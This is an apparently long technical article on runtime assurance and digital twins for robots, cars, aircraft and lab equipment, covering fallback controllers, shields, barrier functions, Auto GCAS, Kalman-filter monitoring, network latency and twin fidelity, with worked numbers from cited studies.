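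In these simulations, the monitor needed to predict only one control step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. On the real robot, the same setting let it stray up to 11.4 metres. With ten steps, each fallback alone kept the robot within the limit, but with the pair it exceeded the limit in three of 43 interventions, by up to 11 centimetres. Only a prediction of 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, kept the robot within a metre in every test. The proof was correct for the mathematical model, which left out wheel slip and motor delay. Jäger and colleagues chose the longer prediction by experiment, so the evidence that the real robot is safe comes from tests rather than from the proof.

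A neural network then steered the robot along an urban test track, with predictions made 12 steps ahead. In three runs, the monitor intervened about once per run, for no more than 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Three runs are too few to show much about rare failures.

Engineers can also choose a fallback by how quickly it must work and how much computing time is available. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, design fallbacks that must return the machine to its normal range by a deadline. Some of them compute a new command less often than others, which frees the processor for other work. For a simulated aircraft that had to correct its pitch, they found five fallbacks that met a one-second deadline and nine that met a 2.5-second deadline.

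### Correcting one command at a time

Switching to the fallback discards all of the main controller's commands, even the safe ones. A shield blocks only the unsafe commands and lets the main controller choose among the rest. The monitor that kept the robot vacuum cleaner out of room 3 worked this way.

Engineers can compute a shield in advance if the machine has a limited number of states and actions. They list the states that break the rule, then add every state in which each available action could lead to a listed state. They repeat the second step until the list stops growing. While the machine runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a listed state. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* that shields reduce computation by covering only a few critical rules instead of the system's complete specification.

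Speed and steering angle vary continuously, so engineers can't list every action. For such machines they can use a control barrier function, written h(x), which gives a number for each state x. The number is positive in the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but only at a rate in proportion to what is left of it. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not shrink at all, so the machine can't cross. If the main controller proposes a command that breaks the inequality, the filter replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies it.

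Suppose the robot car must stay at least two metres from the lorry, so h is the gap minus two metres. As the car approaches, h falls at the car's speed v, and the inequality becomes v ≤ αh. If α is 0.4 per second, the car may drive at up to 8 metres per second when the gap is 22 metres, at up to 2 metres per second when it is 7 metres, and not at all when it is 2 metres.

The brakes limit the choice of α. A car that follows this speed limit exactly has to slow down at a rate of αv, which at 15 metres per second is 0.4 × 15 = 6 m/s², the most its brakes can deliver. A larger α would at some point require more braking than that. With α at 0.4, the filter begins to slow the car at a gap of 39.5 metres and brakes more gently as the car slows. If the brakes responded without delay, a Simplex monitor with the same two-metre margin could start braking at 20.75 metres. Engineers can design a better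 function that takes the stopping distance into account, but this is hard for machines that move in complicated ways.

Jäger and colleagues list further problems. The filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every control step, and it may run out of time, or no command may satisfy all the constraints. Near the edge of the safe region it can also turn on and off rapidly, which wears out motors and brakes. Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands in a weighted average, but the commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the averaged command may steer the system straight into it.

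Sarwar and colleagues propose a program, called an enforcer, that can delay, drop or add commands. They tested it on a simulated adaptive cruise control, which had to keep more than ten metres behind a car travelling at a steady 13.9 metres per second. The cruise control was faulty and kept accelerating, and without the enforcer the gap fell below ten metres. The enforcer made four changes:

| Time | Gap | Command from the cruise control | Change |
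|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 98.9 m | Accelerate | Delayed until 1.29 s, when the gap exceeded 100 m |
| 5.22 s | 100 m | None | "Hold speed" added |
| 9 s | 79.2 m | Accelerate | Dropped |
| 10.67 s | 70 m | None | "Slow down" added |

After 15 seconds the gap was still 55.6 metres. The cruise control issued commands only once a second, and the method's main advantage is that it can add commands in between, as it did twice here. The enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds per command on an ordinary computer. Sarwar and colleagues have not yet tried it on vehicle hardware.

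However, the enforcer was very cautious. When it delayed the first command, the car was travelling at only ten metres per second and falling further behind. Sarwar and colleagues' own formula would have allowed about 35 metres per second at that distance. They had divided the road into zones and allowed acceleration only beyond 100 metres, so the enforcer applied a far stricter rule than the ten-metre limit.

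### Sharing what the two sides perceive

A fallback that has little information about its surroundings also has to be cautious. Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars, uses a laser scanner and a simple geometric program to check a neural network's list of obstacles. Its developers can prove that the program detects any obstacle tall enough for its distance. If the network has missed one, the car brakes to a full stop. But the program has no information about lanes, so the car may also stop for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

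*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety side and the learned side exchange information. When the learned side misses an obstacle, the safety side sends it the obstacle's location, and the learned side can propose a new route. If that route fails the safety check, the car stops. The learned side sends the safety side the lane boundaries, so that the car brakes for obstacles in its own lane, releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores those further away.

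Safety standards normally forbid the trusted side from relying on a neural network's output. Bansal and colleagues prove that the trusted side can use such an output without losing the original guarantee if neither the output nor the function being checked depends on the other. For example, it can use lane detection, because the obstacle detector doesn't use it, but not an image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector, because one error in that step could make both sides miss the same obstacle.

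They tested the lane information in a driving simulator in which the network missed a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each design and situation:

| | Learned driver alone | Perception Simplex | With lane information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
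| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

No car completed its route when an obstacle was in its own lane, partly because each run ended once the car stopped completely. In a second simulator, Bansal and colleagues tested the link in the other direction, which lets the car plan a new route, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes. They have not tested both links together, and their guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

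Bansal and colleagues' design also assumes that lane detection is correct. If the learned components miss an obstacle and also misplace the car's lane, the car may only release the accelerator where the older design would have stopped. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their design is riskier in this case, but they argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. The two failures may coincide more often than this argument suggests, because one neural network in their simulated car produces both outputs from the same sensor data, so fog or a dirty lens could affect both.

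### Taking over from a fighter pilot

Some of the best evidence for runtime assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the pilot of an F-16 fighter aircraft and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to fly into the ground. The pilot fills the role of the high-performance controller, and may be unconscious, disoriented or too focused on a target to notice the danger. The aircraft maker Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the system over nearly three decades.

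Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position, its motion and a model of its performance to repeatedly calculate the path it would follow if it began to recover now, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. The pilot keeps control as long as the path clears the ground by a safe margin. The system applies the Simplex condition, but with a climb instead of a stop. At the last moment when a recovery is still possible, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, which makes the pilot feel five times their normal weight.

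The height needed to recover depends on the dive. An aircraft that dives at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second loses roughly 300 metres while it pulls out at 5g. If it first needs a second to roll level, it loses another 140 metres. The system would have to act at least 440 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and navigation.

The developers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Collision prevention comes last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a needless pull-up at 5g could injure someone or spoil a mission. Pilots would also probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system keeps such interruptions rare by acting at the last moment, and pilots can override it.

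In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than about one in 560 pull-ups.

The Air Force put the system into service in late 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest published count since then, 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, but Lockheed Martin's refers to June 2019 as in the future, so the total has probably risen. One student pilot lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre and the aircraft dived. The system levelled the wings and began to pull up, and the pilot came round in time to help. It is less certain that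 all the conscious pilots in the count would have crashed without the system.

Auto GCAS covers only one kind of accident, in which an undamaged aircraft flies into the ground. Lockheed Martin attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses to such accidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those deaths. The developers built a separate system to prevent collisions between aircraft. Auto GCAS could also fail to detect a new radio mast that is missing from the terrain map.

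Auto GCAS also can't help aircraft that don't carry it. A pilot and a photographer died in 2001 when their jet flew into the ground, and the commander of the squadron that later tested the system told the Air Force Reserve Command that it could have saved them. More than 600 American F-16s now carry it, as does the newer F-35. Israel's F-16s will get it soon, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

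Keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground suits runtime assurance unusually well. The ground doesn't move, accurate maps of it exist, and climbing is nearly always safe, whereas a car in traffic has none of these advantages.

### When stepping in causes harm

A false alarm that makes a car brake hard can cause the kind of crash the monitor was meant to prevent. Engineers can reduce this risk by making the system respond in stages. If the robot car slows gently from 15 to 12 metres per second at the first sign of trouble, its stopping distance falls from 21.75 to 14.4 metres. The monitor then has time to take more readings before the car has to brake hard, and a false alarm delays the car by only a few seconds.

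The monitor also has to determine when to hand control back. If it does so as soon as the gap is a centimetre above the limit, the main controller may speed up and cross the limit again. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable. The usual solution is to set two limits. For example, the fallback could take over at 21.75 metres but give control back only at 30. Jäger and colleagues make their robot wait until it is close to its path and pointing nearly the right way. Adhikary and Dey keep each fallback in control for at least two steps.

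These rules check whether the machine has recovered, but the fault may still be there. If mud on the camera caused the first alarm, the car will soon be in the same danger. A sensible extra rule would keep the fallback in charge after several takeovers in a short time, until a person has inspected the car.

Sometimes there is no safe action to switch to. If a pedestrian steps out ten metres in front of the robot car, the car will hit them at nearly 12 metres per second even if it brakes as soon as it can. Every action breaks the constraint, so a yes-or-no verdict can't help the car choose between them. Engineers have to add a second criterion, such as the lowest speed at impact. Sarwar and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee. They call a rule enforceable only if, from every permitted state, at least one command leads to another permitted state.

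Stopping in a live traffic lane is a more common example. A lorry travelling at 25 m/s needs 100 metres to stop if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and its brakes slow it at 5 m/s². If a bend hides the stationary car until the lorry is 80 metres away, the lorry hits it at about 14 m/s. The car stayed within its own constraint because the rule covered only the gap in front of it.

A fallback that drives to the hard shoulder would be safer than one that stops in the lane, but it has to detect lanes and other traffic, and a failure in either function may have triggered the alarm. It is also harder to verify than a fallback that only brakes. Engineers can therefore give the car an ordered list of fallbacks, with the hard shoulder first and a stop in the lane as the last resort, and have the monitor check which ones still work.

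A fallback can also keep a car safe but make it fail its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) presents a monitor that checks the whole mission. It simulates each command from the route planner several steps ahead and rejects the command if the car would get into danger, miss a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or run out of fuel. In 108 simulated missions with a faulty planner, the monitor raised the success rate from 44% to 73%. An ordinary Simplex monitor left the rate at 44% because it checked only the car's immediate safety.

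On trips without faults, the new monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. It rejected 8% with the setting Tsai and Hariri recommend.

In all 30 missions that still failed under the new monitor, the fallback had taken over before the failure. In 24 of them the car also became unsafe, and most of the failures happened in dense traffic. The fallback only keeps to its lane and slows down. The monitor checks where the planner's command would lead, but not whether the fallback could recover from the present state, which is the condition that makes Simplex sound.

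## What does a digital twin add to a monitor?

Tsai and Hariri's mission monitor can simulate a command before letting it through only because it has a model of the car. A digital twin gives a monitor such a model for one particular machine, and engineers combine the two in four main ways:

| Use | What the twin computes | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing | What a healthy machine would do after the same commands | Raises an alarm if the measurements differ too much |
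| Estimating | A quantity that no sensor measures | Checks a rule about that quantity |
| Trying out | The result of a proposed command | Lets the command through only if the predicted trace keeps the rule |
| Testing | A simulated run, often with a deliberate fault | Has to raise the right alarms before engineers release it |

### An incubator with its lid open

Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark study digital twins using a small incubator, a styrofoam box with a heater, a fan and three temperature sensors. Its controller switches the heater on and off to keep the air near a target temperature. The twin describes the box by the temperatures of its air and heater, but no sensor measures the heater.

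Feng, Gomes and Larsen (2023), in *Model-Based Monitoring and State Estimation for Digital Twins*, explain how the twin works out both temperatures. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a model's predictions with noisy measurements. For each new reading, the filter takes four steps:

1. It predicts both temperatures from its previous estimate, the heater's on/off signal and the room temperature.
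2. It subtracts the predicted air temperature from the measured one.
3. It corrects its prediction by a fraction of that difference.
4. It calculates how uncertain the new estimate is, for use in the next round.

For the air temperature alone, the correction is

estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + Q)

where P is the variance of the prediction and Q is the variance of the sensor noise. Suppose the filter predicts 35.0 degrees, P is 0.01 and Q is 0.04. K is then 0.2, so a reading of 34.5 degrees gives an estimate of 34.9.

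The difference between measurement and prediction can also trigger an alarm. In this example, that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.22 degrees (the square root of 0.05). Noise alone produces a difference of half a degree or more in about one reading in 40, so an alarm set at half a degree would go off too often. If someone opens the lid and the reading drops to 33 degrees, the difference is nine standard deviations, which is too large for noise to be a plausible explanation.

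Feng and colleagues tried this on the real incubator by opening the lid for about a minute. The measured temperature moved away from the filter's estimate because the model describes only a closed box. After they closed the lid, the gap shrank slowly and was still there when they opened the lid again more than eight minutes later. A monitor with a sensitive threshold could therefore report an open lid for minutes after someone has closed it. The fault is visible in the data, but Feng and colleagues give no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a detector would work.

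Engineers can't identify the cause from the gap alone either, since a weak heater or a cold object in the box could also produce one. If they set K high, the estimate follows the sensor closely, so a slowly developing fault may never produce a large gap.

### Quantities that no sensor measures

The same filter estimates the heater's temperature. If the air warms faster than predicted, the heater is probably hotter than estimated, so the filter raises its estimates of both the air and heater temperatures. A monitor could then check a rule such as "the heater must never exceed 60 degrees" without a sensor on the heater.

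This depends on the model. If the fan fails, less heat reaches the air. The air cools, and the filter lowers its estimate of the heater's temperature while the heater is overheating. The comparison of air temperatures may raise an alarm, but the rule about the heater won't. A monitor that relies on an estimate should therefore also check that comparison.

A twin can also fill gaps in the data. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a research reactor's twin, which uses a Kalman filter to keep predicting the reactor's state when the connection fails. The filter's uncertainty grows with every missing measurement, so a monitor that uses the estimate should widen its safety margin until the measurements return.

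Naeem, Seceleanu and Seceleanu, in *Contract-Based Runtime Monitoring for a Smart House Digital Twin*, go further and let the twin control the machine. In their model house, a fan must start above 30 degrees and stop below 25. If the temperature reading disappears, a neural network predicts it from the last three values. If the controller breaks a rule, a second neural network, trained to imitate the controller, takes over. The house kept working when the researchers removed sections of the temperature data, but the predictions were sometimes off, partly because the temperature network's input doesn't include whether the fan is running. In runtime assurance, the fallback is usually simpler and better understood than the program it replaces. Here the reverse is true, which may be acceptable for a fan but not for a car's brakes.

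### Three seconds to start saving energy

When the incubator's twin detects an open lid, another of its programs lowers the target temperature from 35 to 21 degrees, to avoid heating the room. Kristensen, Bonizzi and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Systems utilizing Digital Twins as a Service*, add a monitor to check that this happens in time:

□(anomaly → ◇[0,3] energy_saving)

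Whenever the twin reports an anomaly, energy saving must start within three seconds. In two runs, the twin reports an anomaly at second 60. Energy saving starts two seconds later in run A and four seconds later in run B.

| Time | Anomaly reported | Run A: energy saving | Run A: verdict | Run B: energy saving | Run B: verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 s | No | Off | Not yet decided | Off | Not yet decided |
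| 60 s | Yes | Off | Not yet decided | Off | Not yet decided |
| 62 s | Yes | On | Not yet decided | Off | Not yet decided |
| 63 s | Yes | On | Not yet decided | Off | Violated |
| 64 s | Yes | On | Not yet decided | On | Violated |

Run A passes, though a pass is never final for an "always" rule with no end point. Run B breaks the rule at second 63, one second before energy saving starts.

This rule checks only the twin's programs. The three seconds begin when the twin reports an anomaly, so if the filter never detects the open lid, the rule still holds while the heater warms the room. To cover the whole response, engineers would need a second rule for how soon the twin must detect the open lid, and a separate lid sensor to check that rule.

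Kristensen and colleagues show five ways of attaching the monitor:

| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Co-simulation before release | The monitor runs with the twin's programs on artificial data that contain an anomaly at second 60 | It covers only the faults that engineers simulate |
| Service inside the twin | A small Python program passes live messages to the same monitor | The monitor starts and stops with the twin |
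| Separate server | The twin sends its status over a network and receives a verdict | The monitor depends on the connection |
| Passive monitor | The monitor sends an alert if the lid has been open for three time steps and energy saving is off | Somebody has to respond |
| Active monitor | The monitor starts energy saving itself if the lid is still open after three time steps | Nothing checks whether its command worked |

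Co-simulation runs several simulators together and exchanges values between them at each step, so each part of a machine can have its own kind of model. The incubator's co-simulation, internal service and separate server all use NuRV, a tool that generates monitors from LTL formulas. NuRV can export the monitor as a standard simulation component, so engineers can test it before release and later connect the same program to the machine. A separate server suits a twin that engineers restart often, since the monitor keeps running through the restarts.

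The passive and active monitors use TeSSLa and check a slightly different rule from the formula. If someone opens the lid for two seconds and energy saving never starts, this breaks the formula, which doesn't require the lid to stay open. The TeSSLa monitors send no alert because the lid is closed again by the third step. The engineers could want either rule, but they should choose one deliberately.

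They also have to check what counts as a "step". The NuRV version allows three time steps instead of three seconds, and the internal service takes a step whenever a message arrives, so if messages arrive every two seconds, the monitor allows six seconds. A co-simulation with one-second steps wouldn't reveal this.

### How much difference is normal?

A twin never matches its machine exactly. Hallé, Soueidi and Falcone (2023), in *Leveraging Runtime Verification for the Monitoring of Digital Twins*, list harmless reasons for differences: sensors are imprecise, two nearly simultaneous events may appear in either order, and a coarse model may leave out details that affect the outcome. To allow for these differences, they suggest that the monitor compare the two outputs loosely, for example by averaging the last few readings of each. Alternatively, the twin can produce a range of possible outputs,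 and the monitor raises an alarm if the real output is outside it.

They also describe a method that doesn't require the twin to run all the time. Engineers work out in advance which conditions always hold for the twin's behaviour, and ordinary monitors check the machine against them. If the machine breaks one of these conditions, it has done something the twin could not do. This method helps when the twin is too slow or needs too much computing power to run continuously.

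*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies a similar idea to Autoware, an open-source driving program. The paper proves that an abstract model of the controller is safe and brings the car close to its next waypoint. A monitor then checks that the real program's behaviour stays close enough to the model's for the proof to apply.

How closely a twin must match the real system depends on how the twin will be used. *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (2025) runs a twin alongside an underwater vehicle and gives it the same commands. The twin only approximates the forces of the water, so it is suited to spotting sudden events but not to making long predictions.

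In *Uncertainty quantification and runtime monitoring using environment-aware digital twins*, Woodcock, Gomes and colleagues (2021) use the twin to set the tolerance. Their example is a farm vehicle that should drive within ten centimetres of a straight line. Errors in its position, heading, speed and steering push it off course, so even a healthy vehicle sometimes crosses the limit. They simulated 10,000 runs with random errors of a realistic size and recorded the largest and the longest violation in each. They didn't treat violations within a run as independent evidence, because the steering correction after one violation affects the chance of the next.

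The monitor then measures how much each signal fluctuates on the real vehicle and alerts the user if the noise differs too much from that in the simulations. It also measures the violations and alerts the user if they don't match the simulated ones. Suppose the engineers assumed a typical position error of ten centimetres, but the satellite receiver's error grows to 25 centimetres under trees. The noise check would show that the simulated tolerances no longer apply, perhaps before the vehicle has left its lane.

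Woodcock and colleagues used only simulated data, so nobody has yet shown that the alerts are useful on a real farm. The method also must not change hard limits. If the simulations show that a vehicle regularly comes too close to a ditch, the right response is to improve the vehicle or widen the margin, not to have the monitor treat this as normal. The same simulations can help choose a fix. When Woodcock and colleagues compared two upgrades, a better satellite receiver reduced violations more than a better steering motor.

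### Trying a command before the machine executes it

A twin can also predict what a command would do. Before the machine acts, a program copies the twin's current state, runs the command on the copy and gives the predicted trace to a monitor. The machine receives the command only if that trace satisfies every rule.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) requires this test in a laboratory where an AI agent proposes the experiments. The simulation tracks distinct states, not continuous physics, so it could probably catch an instruction to take liquid from an empty tube, but not an air bubble in a pipette. *CoEnv* (2026) applies the idea to robot arms. A language model writes a program for the arms, the program runs in a twin, and a further check confirms that the space the arms will move through is clear. The paper says these steps reduce the risk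 but don't remove it. A person supervised every run on real arms, with barriers and emergency stops in place.

In both examples, very little changes while the twin is working. If a simulation takes ten seconds, the tubes are still where they were. Cars lack this advantage, because by the time the twin finds a path clear, a pedestrian may have stepped into it.

### A robot on a yoga mat

Betzer, Boudjadar and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty*, designed such a system for a moving robot. The TurtleBot3 is a small two-wheeled robot with a laser scanner. In their design, it sends each planned command to a twin in the cloud and carries it out only if the twin's monitors approve. They defined three rules:

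- The robot must always be able to brake before it reaches an obstacle.
- Its actual speed must stay close to the speed its wheels are meant to produce.
- Neighbouring laser readings must not differ too much, since a real obstacle should appear in more than one of them.

They tested only the speed rule. The robot drove over a yoga mat with objects underneath, at target speeds of 0.015 to 0.1 metres per second. With its normal software, it got stuck on a small bump after about 100 seconds, freed itself when the target speed rose again, and later got stuck for good. With the twin, it got over the bumps. The mean squared difference between actual and target speed fell by about 41%, from 0.0017 to 0.0010. The square root of this figure, which gives the typical error, fell by 23%, from about 4.1 to 3.2 centimetres per second.

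The twin may have contributed very little to this. Its program calculated how far the robot was below its intended speed, added half of that shortfall to the command, and capped the result at the robot's top speed of 0.22 metres per second. This is proportional feedback, one of the simplest methods in control engineering, and it needs no simulation of the robot. It does need a good measurement of the robot's actual speed. Wheel sensors can't provide one when the wheels spin on the spot, so Betzer and colleagues calculated the robot's movement from its laser scans, which doesn't require a twin either.

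They compared the corrected robot only with an uncorrected one and plotted one run of each. Measuring the twin's contribution would require a comparison, over several runs, with the same correction running on the robot itself. They also tested a handwritten Python version of the monitor instead of the one TeSSLa had generated. The correction makes a stuck robot push harder, which helps on a bump but is harmful if the obstacle is someone's foot. The braking rule, which they did not test, would have to prevent that.

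Boudjadar and Frasheri, two members of the team, published a follow-up in 2025, *A Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Analysis and Mitigation for Autonomous Robots*, in which the twin also rebuilds laser readings spoiled by dust or an obstruction. It takes the last good reading and subtracts the distance the robot has travelled since. If the wall ahead was one metre away and the robot has moved four centimetres, the new reading is 96 centimetres. The twin then runs five monitors on the completed data and intervenes only if one of them finds a problem.

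Boudjadar and Frasheri report that the system dealt with 70% of the problems in time on a spongy floor and a steep slope. They don't compare it with a simpler program on the robot. The reconstruction assumes that nothing except the robot moves. If a child steps in front of the robot while its scanner is blocked, the rebuilt data will still show an empty floor, and the braking monitor will approve the next command.

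### Testing the monitor before release

A stronger experiment changes one thing at a time and repeats each run. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* with two simulated drones and a ground vehicle that run real autopilot software. Each vehicle has a safety monitor that can veto commands, for example when an obstacle is too close. They replaced one drone's steering program with a faulty one that flew it towards a building and ignored vetoes.

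In the first version of the design, the steering program itself was supposed to obey the monitor's veto. The drone hit the building at 4.94 metres per second in all ten runs. The second version added a separate gate between the steering program and the autopilot that passed on only commands the monitor had approved. The drone then stopped about six metres from the building in all ten runs. The monitor and its rules were the same in both versions, so the gate explains the difference. With only ten runs, the true collision rate with the gate could still be as high as 28%, according to the reported 95% interval.

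The simulation also exposed an unexpected mistake. In an early version, the software sent both drones to the same target and they collided. The monitor was working, but each drone measured distance with a single forward-pointing laser beam, and the other drone approached from outside that beam. Borghoff and colleagues found this before building any hardware. Because no physical swarm exists yet, their "twin" is strictly speaking a model, and tests on real vehicles are still needed.

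In *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation*, Awaad, Elged and colleagues tested monitors for safe distance, speed limit and collisions on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the CARLA driving simulator. Apollo drove for 135 seconds without an alarm. They then put faults into its code. When they doubled the speed limit that Apollo's planner used, the monitor recorded 227 violations in 120 seconds. Other faults made the car follow too closely or hit the car in front, and the relevant monitors detected the violations each time.

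Inserting faults is a good way to find out whether a silent monitor works. But 135 seconds is too short to learn much about false alarms, since a monitor that raises one per hour on average would stay silent for that long about 96% of the time. The number of violations can also be misleading. The collision monitor checked the rule at every step of the simulation, so it recorded many violations after a single crash. Counting each unbroken stretch of violations as one event, as Woodcock and colleagues do, gives a more useful figure.

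The tests also missed an apparent error in the monitor. The published code calculates the safe distance with the RSS formula, but it uses the maximum braking figure instead of the maximum acceleration to work out how much speed the following car could gain during its response time. With the response time of 0.01 seconds that Awaad and colleagues chose, the error adds only about 13 centimetres to the safe distance at 30 kilometres per hour. With a response time of half a second, it would add about nine metres and cause many false alarms. A fault that makes the car drive far too close triggers the alarm with or without the error, so engineers also need test runs that barely keep or barely break the rule to find such errors.

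The co-simulation can have faults too. In *Verification of Digital Twins through Statistical Model Checking*, Gunasekaran and Haverkort studied a digital twin of a scaled-down autonomous lorry. The simulated lorry always crashed before reaching its dock. The twin's four programs exchanged messages with nothing to coordinate them. Logs of about 50,000 entries over three minutes showed that the simulated lorry exchanged roughly ten rounds of messages with its steering controller, then ten with its route planner, and so on, so its steering commands came in bursts. An alarm in such a test may have nothing to do with the real lorry, so engineers should check the simulation's timing before concluding that the lorry or the monitor is at fault. Whether the models are accurate enough is a separate question.

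### Which checks can run somewhere else?

Twins often run in the cloud because a small robot's computer is too slow for them, so data have to travel to the twin and the answer has to come back. A car moving at 15 metres per second covers 1.5 metres during a 100-millisecond round trip. The robot car from the runtime-assurance example needs 21.75 metres to stop. If its monitor raises the alarm at exactly that distance from the lorry but the alarm takes 100 milliseconds to arrive, the car hits the lorry at 4.2 metres per second.

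Real delays can be longer. *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation* (2026) measured delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds from a vehicle to the cloud and 150 to 200 back. At 15 metres per second, a vehicle travels up to 4.5 metres in that combined time. Doing the heavy computing on a nearby machine cut the return delay to 100 to 150 milliseconds. For the TurtleBot3, Boudjadar and Frasheri measured response times mostly between 0.143 and 0.2 seconds, but sometimes up to 0.25. The robot takes new readings every 0.2 seconds, so some corrections came too late. At its top speed, it moves only 5.5 centimetres in 0.25 seconds, while the car would move 3.75 metres.

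Engineers have to plan for slow messages rather than typical ones. For a miniature vehicle with a radio link, *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) reports that 5% of camera delays exceeded 119 milliseconds, about twice the median. At ten images a second, that is about one such delay every two seconds. Tests on the vehicle's twin also measured how added delays affect its steering, but those delays were constant, while the real ones came in bursts. In *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026), braking from the cloud kept a safe margin at lower speeds, but an unusually long connection delay of 55 to 65 milliseconds made a fast lorry brake too late.

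A check can run remotely if the machine is safe while it waits and stays safe if no answer comes. That gives roughly this division:

| Check | Where it can run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance, collision avoidance, switching to the fallback | On board | A late answer can cause a crash |
| Forecasts of the next few seconds | Remotely, as advice | On-board checks must be enough without them |
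| Energy saving in the incubator | Remotely | The rule allows three seconds |
| Trying out a laboratory procedure | Remotely | The equipment can wait |
| Brake wear, sensor noise and updated tolerances | Remotely | These change over hours or weeks |

Remote forecasts need an expiry time. *Embodied AI in 6G Networks* (2026) proposes that each update from a twin include a timestamp and an estimate of its uncertainty, and that the robot discard updates that are too old or too uncertain for the action it is planning. The acceptable age depends on the robot's speed. If the delivery robot has 30 centimetres to spare and travels at 1.5 metres per second, it covers that distance in 0.2 seconds, so a forecast that old leaves no margin. A timestamp doesn't protect against falsified data, so the on-board monitor must also be able to reject the twin's proposals.

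*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a design that follows this division. At every control step, the robot itself runs the safety checks and the program that brings it to a safe stop. A larger model, which can run elsewhere, ranks the possible actions, and the robot uses the ranking when it arrives in time. If the ranking is too old or the connection fails, the robot performs its task less well but still enforces the same safety rules.

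## How closely must the twin match reality, and how is the match measured?

A twin can match its machine closely in one respect and badly in another. Suppose the delivery robot's twin predicts stopping distances to within two centimetres, but its simulated camera gives the same clear picture in all weather. Engineers could use the twin to check the brakes, but not to check whether the robot would detect a pedestrian in fog. Fidelity means how accurately a model reproduces the properties that matter for its use, so engineers have to assess a twin's fidelity separately for each constraint it helps to check.

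Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, gave the same commands to a small self-driving car and to its twin. The real car needed 18 centimetres to brake, and the twin's braking distance differed by two centimetres. In right turns, the average turning radius was 1.14 metres for the real car and 0.98 metres for the twin. In left turns, the real car's radius was 1.79 metres but the twin's was still 0.98, because the twin doesn't reproduce the real car's uneven steering. The twin's predictions of whether the car will get round an obstacle could therefore be much less reliable for left turns than for right turns.

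Even the braking result is weaker than it looks, because the twin approached about a third more slowly than the real car and so should have stopped in much less than 16 centimetres. Two errors seem to have partly cancelled out, which might not happen at another speed.

### When a prediction settles the matter

Suppose the twin predicts that the robot will pass a bollard with 0.8 metres to spare. Whether that is enough depends on how wrong the twin can be. Let ε be the largest difference, at any moment, between a signal in the twin and the same signal in reality. If the terms of the constraint change no faster than their signals, the predicted and real robustness values differ by at most ε. This is because, for a basic statement such as x > c, the monitor computes x − c, which is off by no more than x is. Every later step only reverses a sign or picks the smallest or largest of several values,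 so the error still can't exceed ε.

If ε is 0.5 metres, the real clearance is between 0.3 and 1.3 metres, and the robot will pass the bollard safely. If ε is 1 metre, the real clearance is between −0.2 and 1.8 metres, so the robot could hit the bollard. The engineers then need a more accurate twin or a wider path.

The condition about the terms matters because many constraints magnify errors. The robot car from the runtime-assurance example needs 21.75 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. If the twin's speed is 15 metres per second but the car's real speed is 15.5, the car needs 23.12 metres. If the gap to the lorry is also wrong by half a metre, the robustness value can be wrong by almost 1.9 metres, nearly four times the error in either signal.

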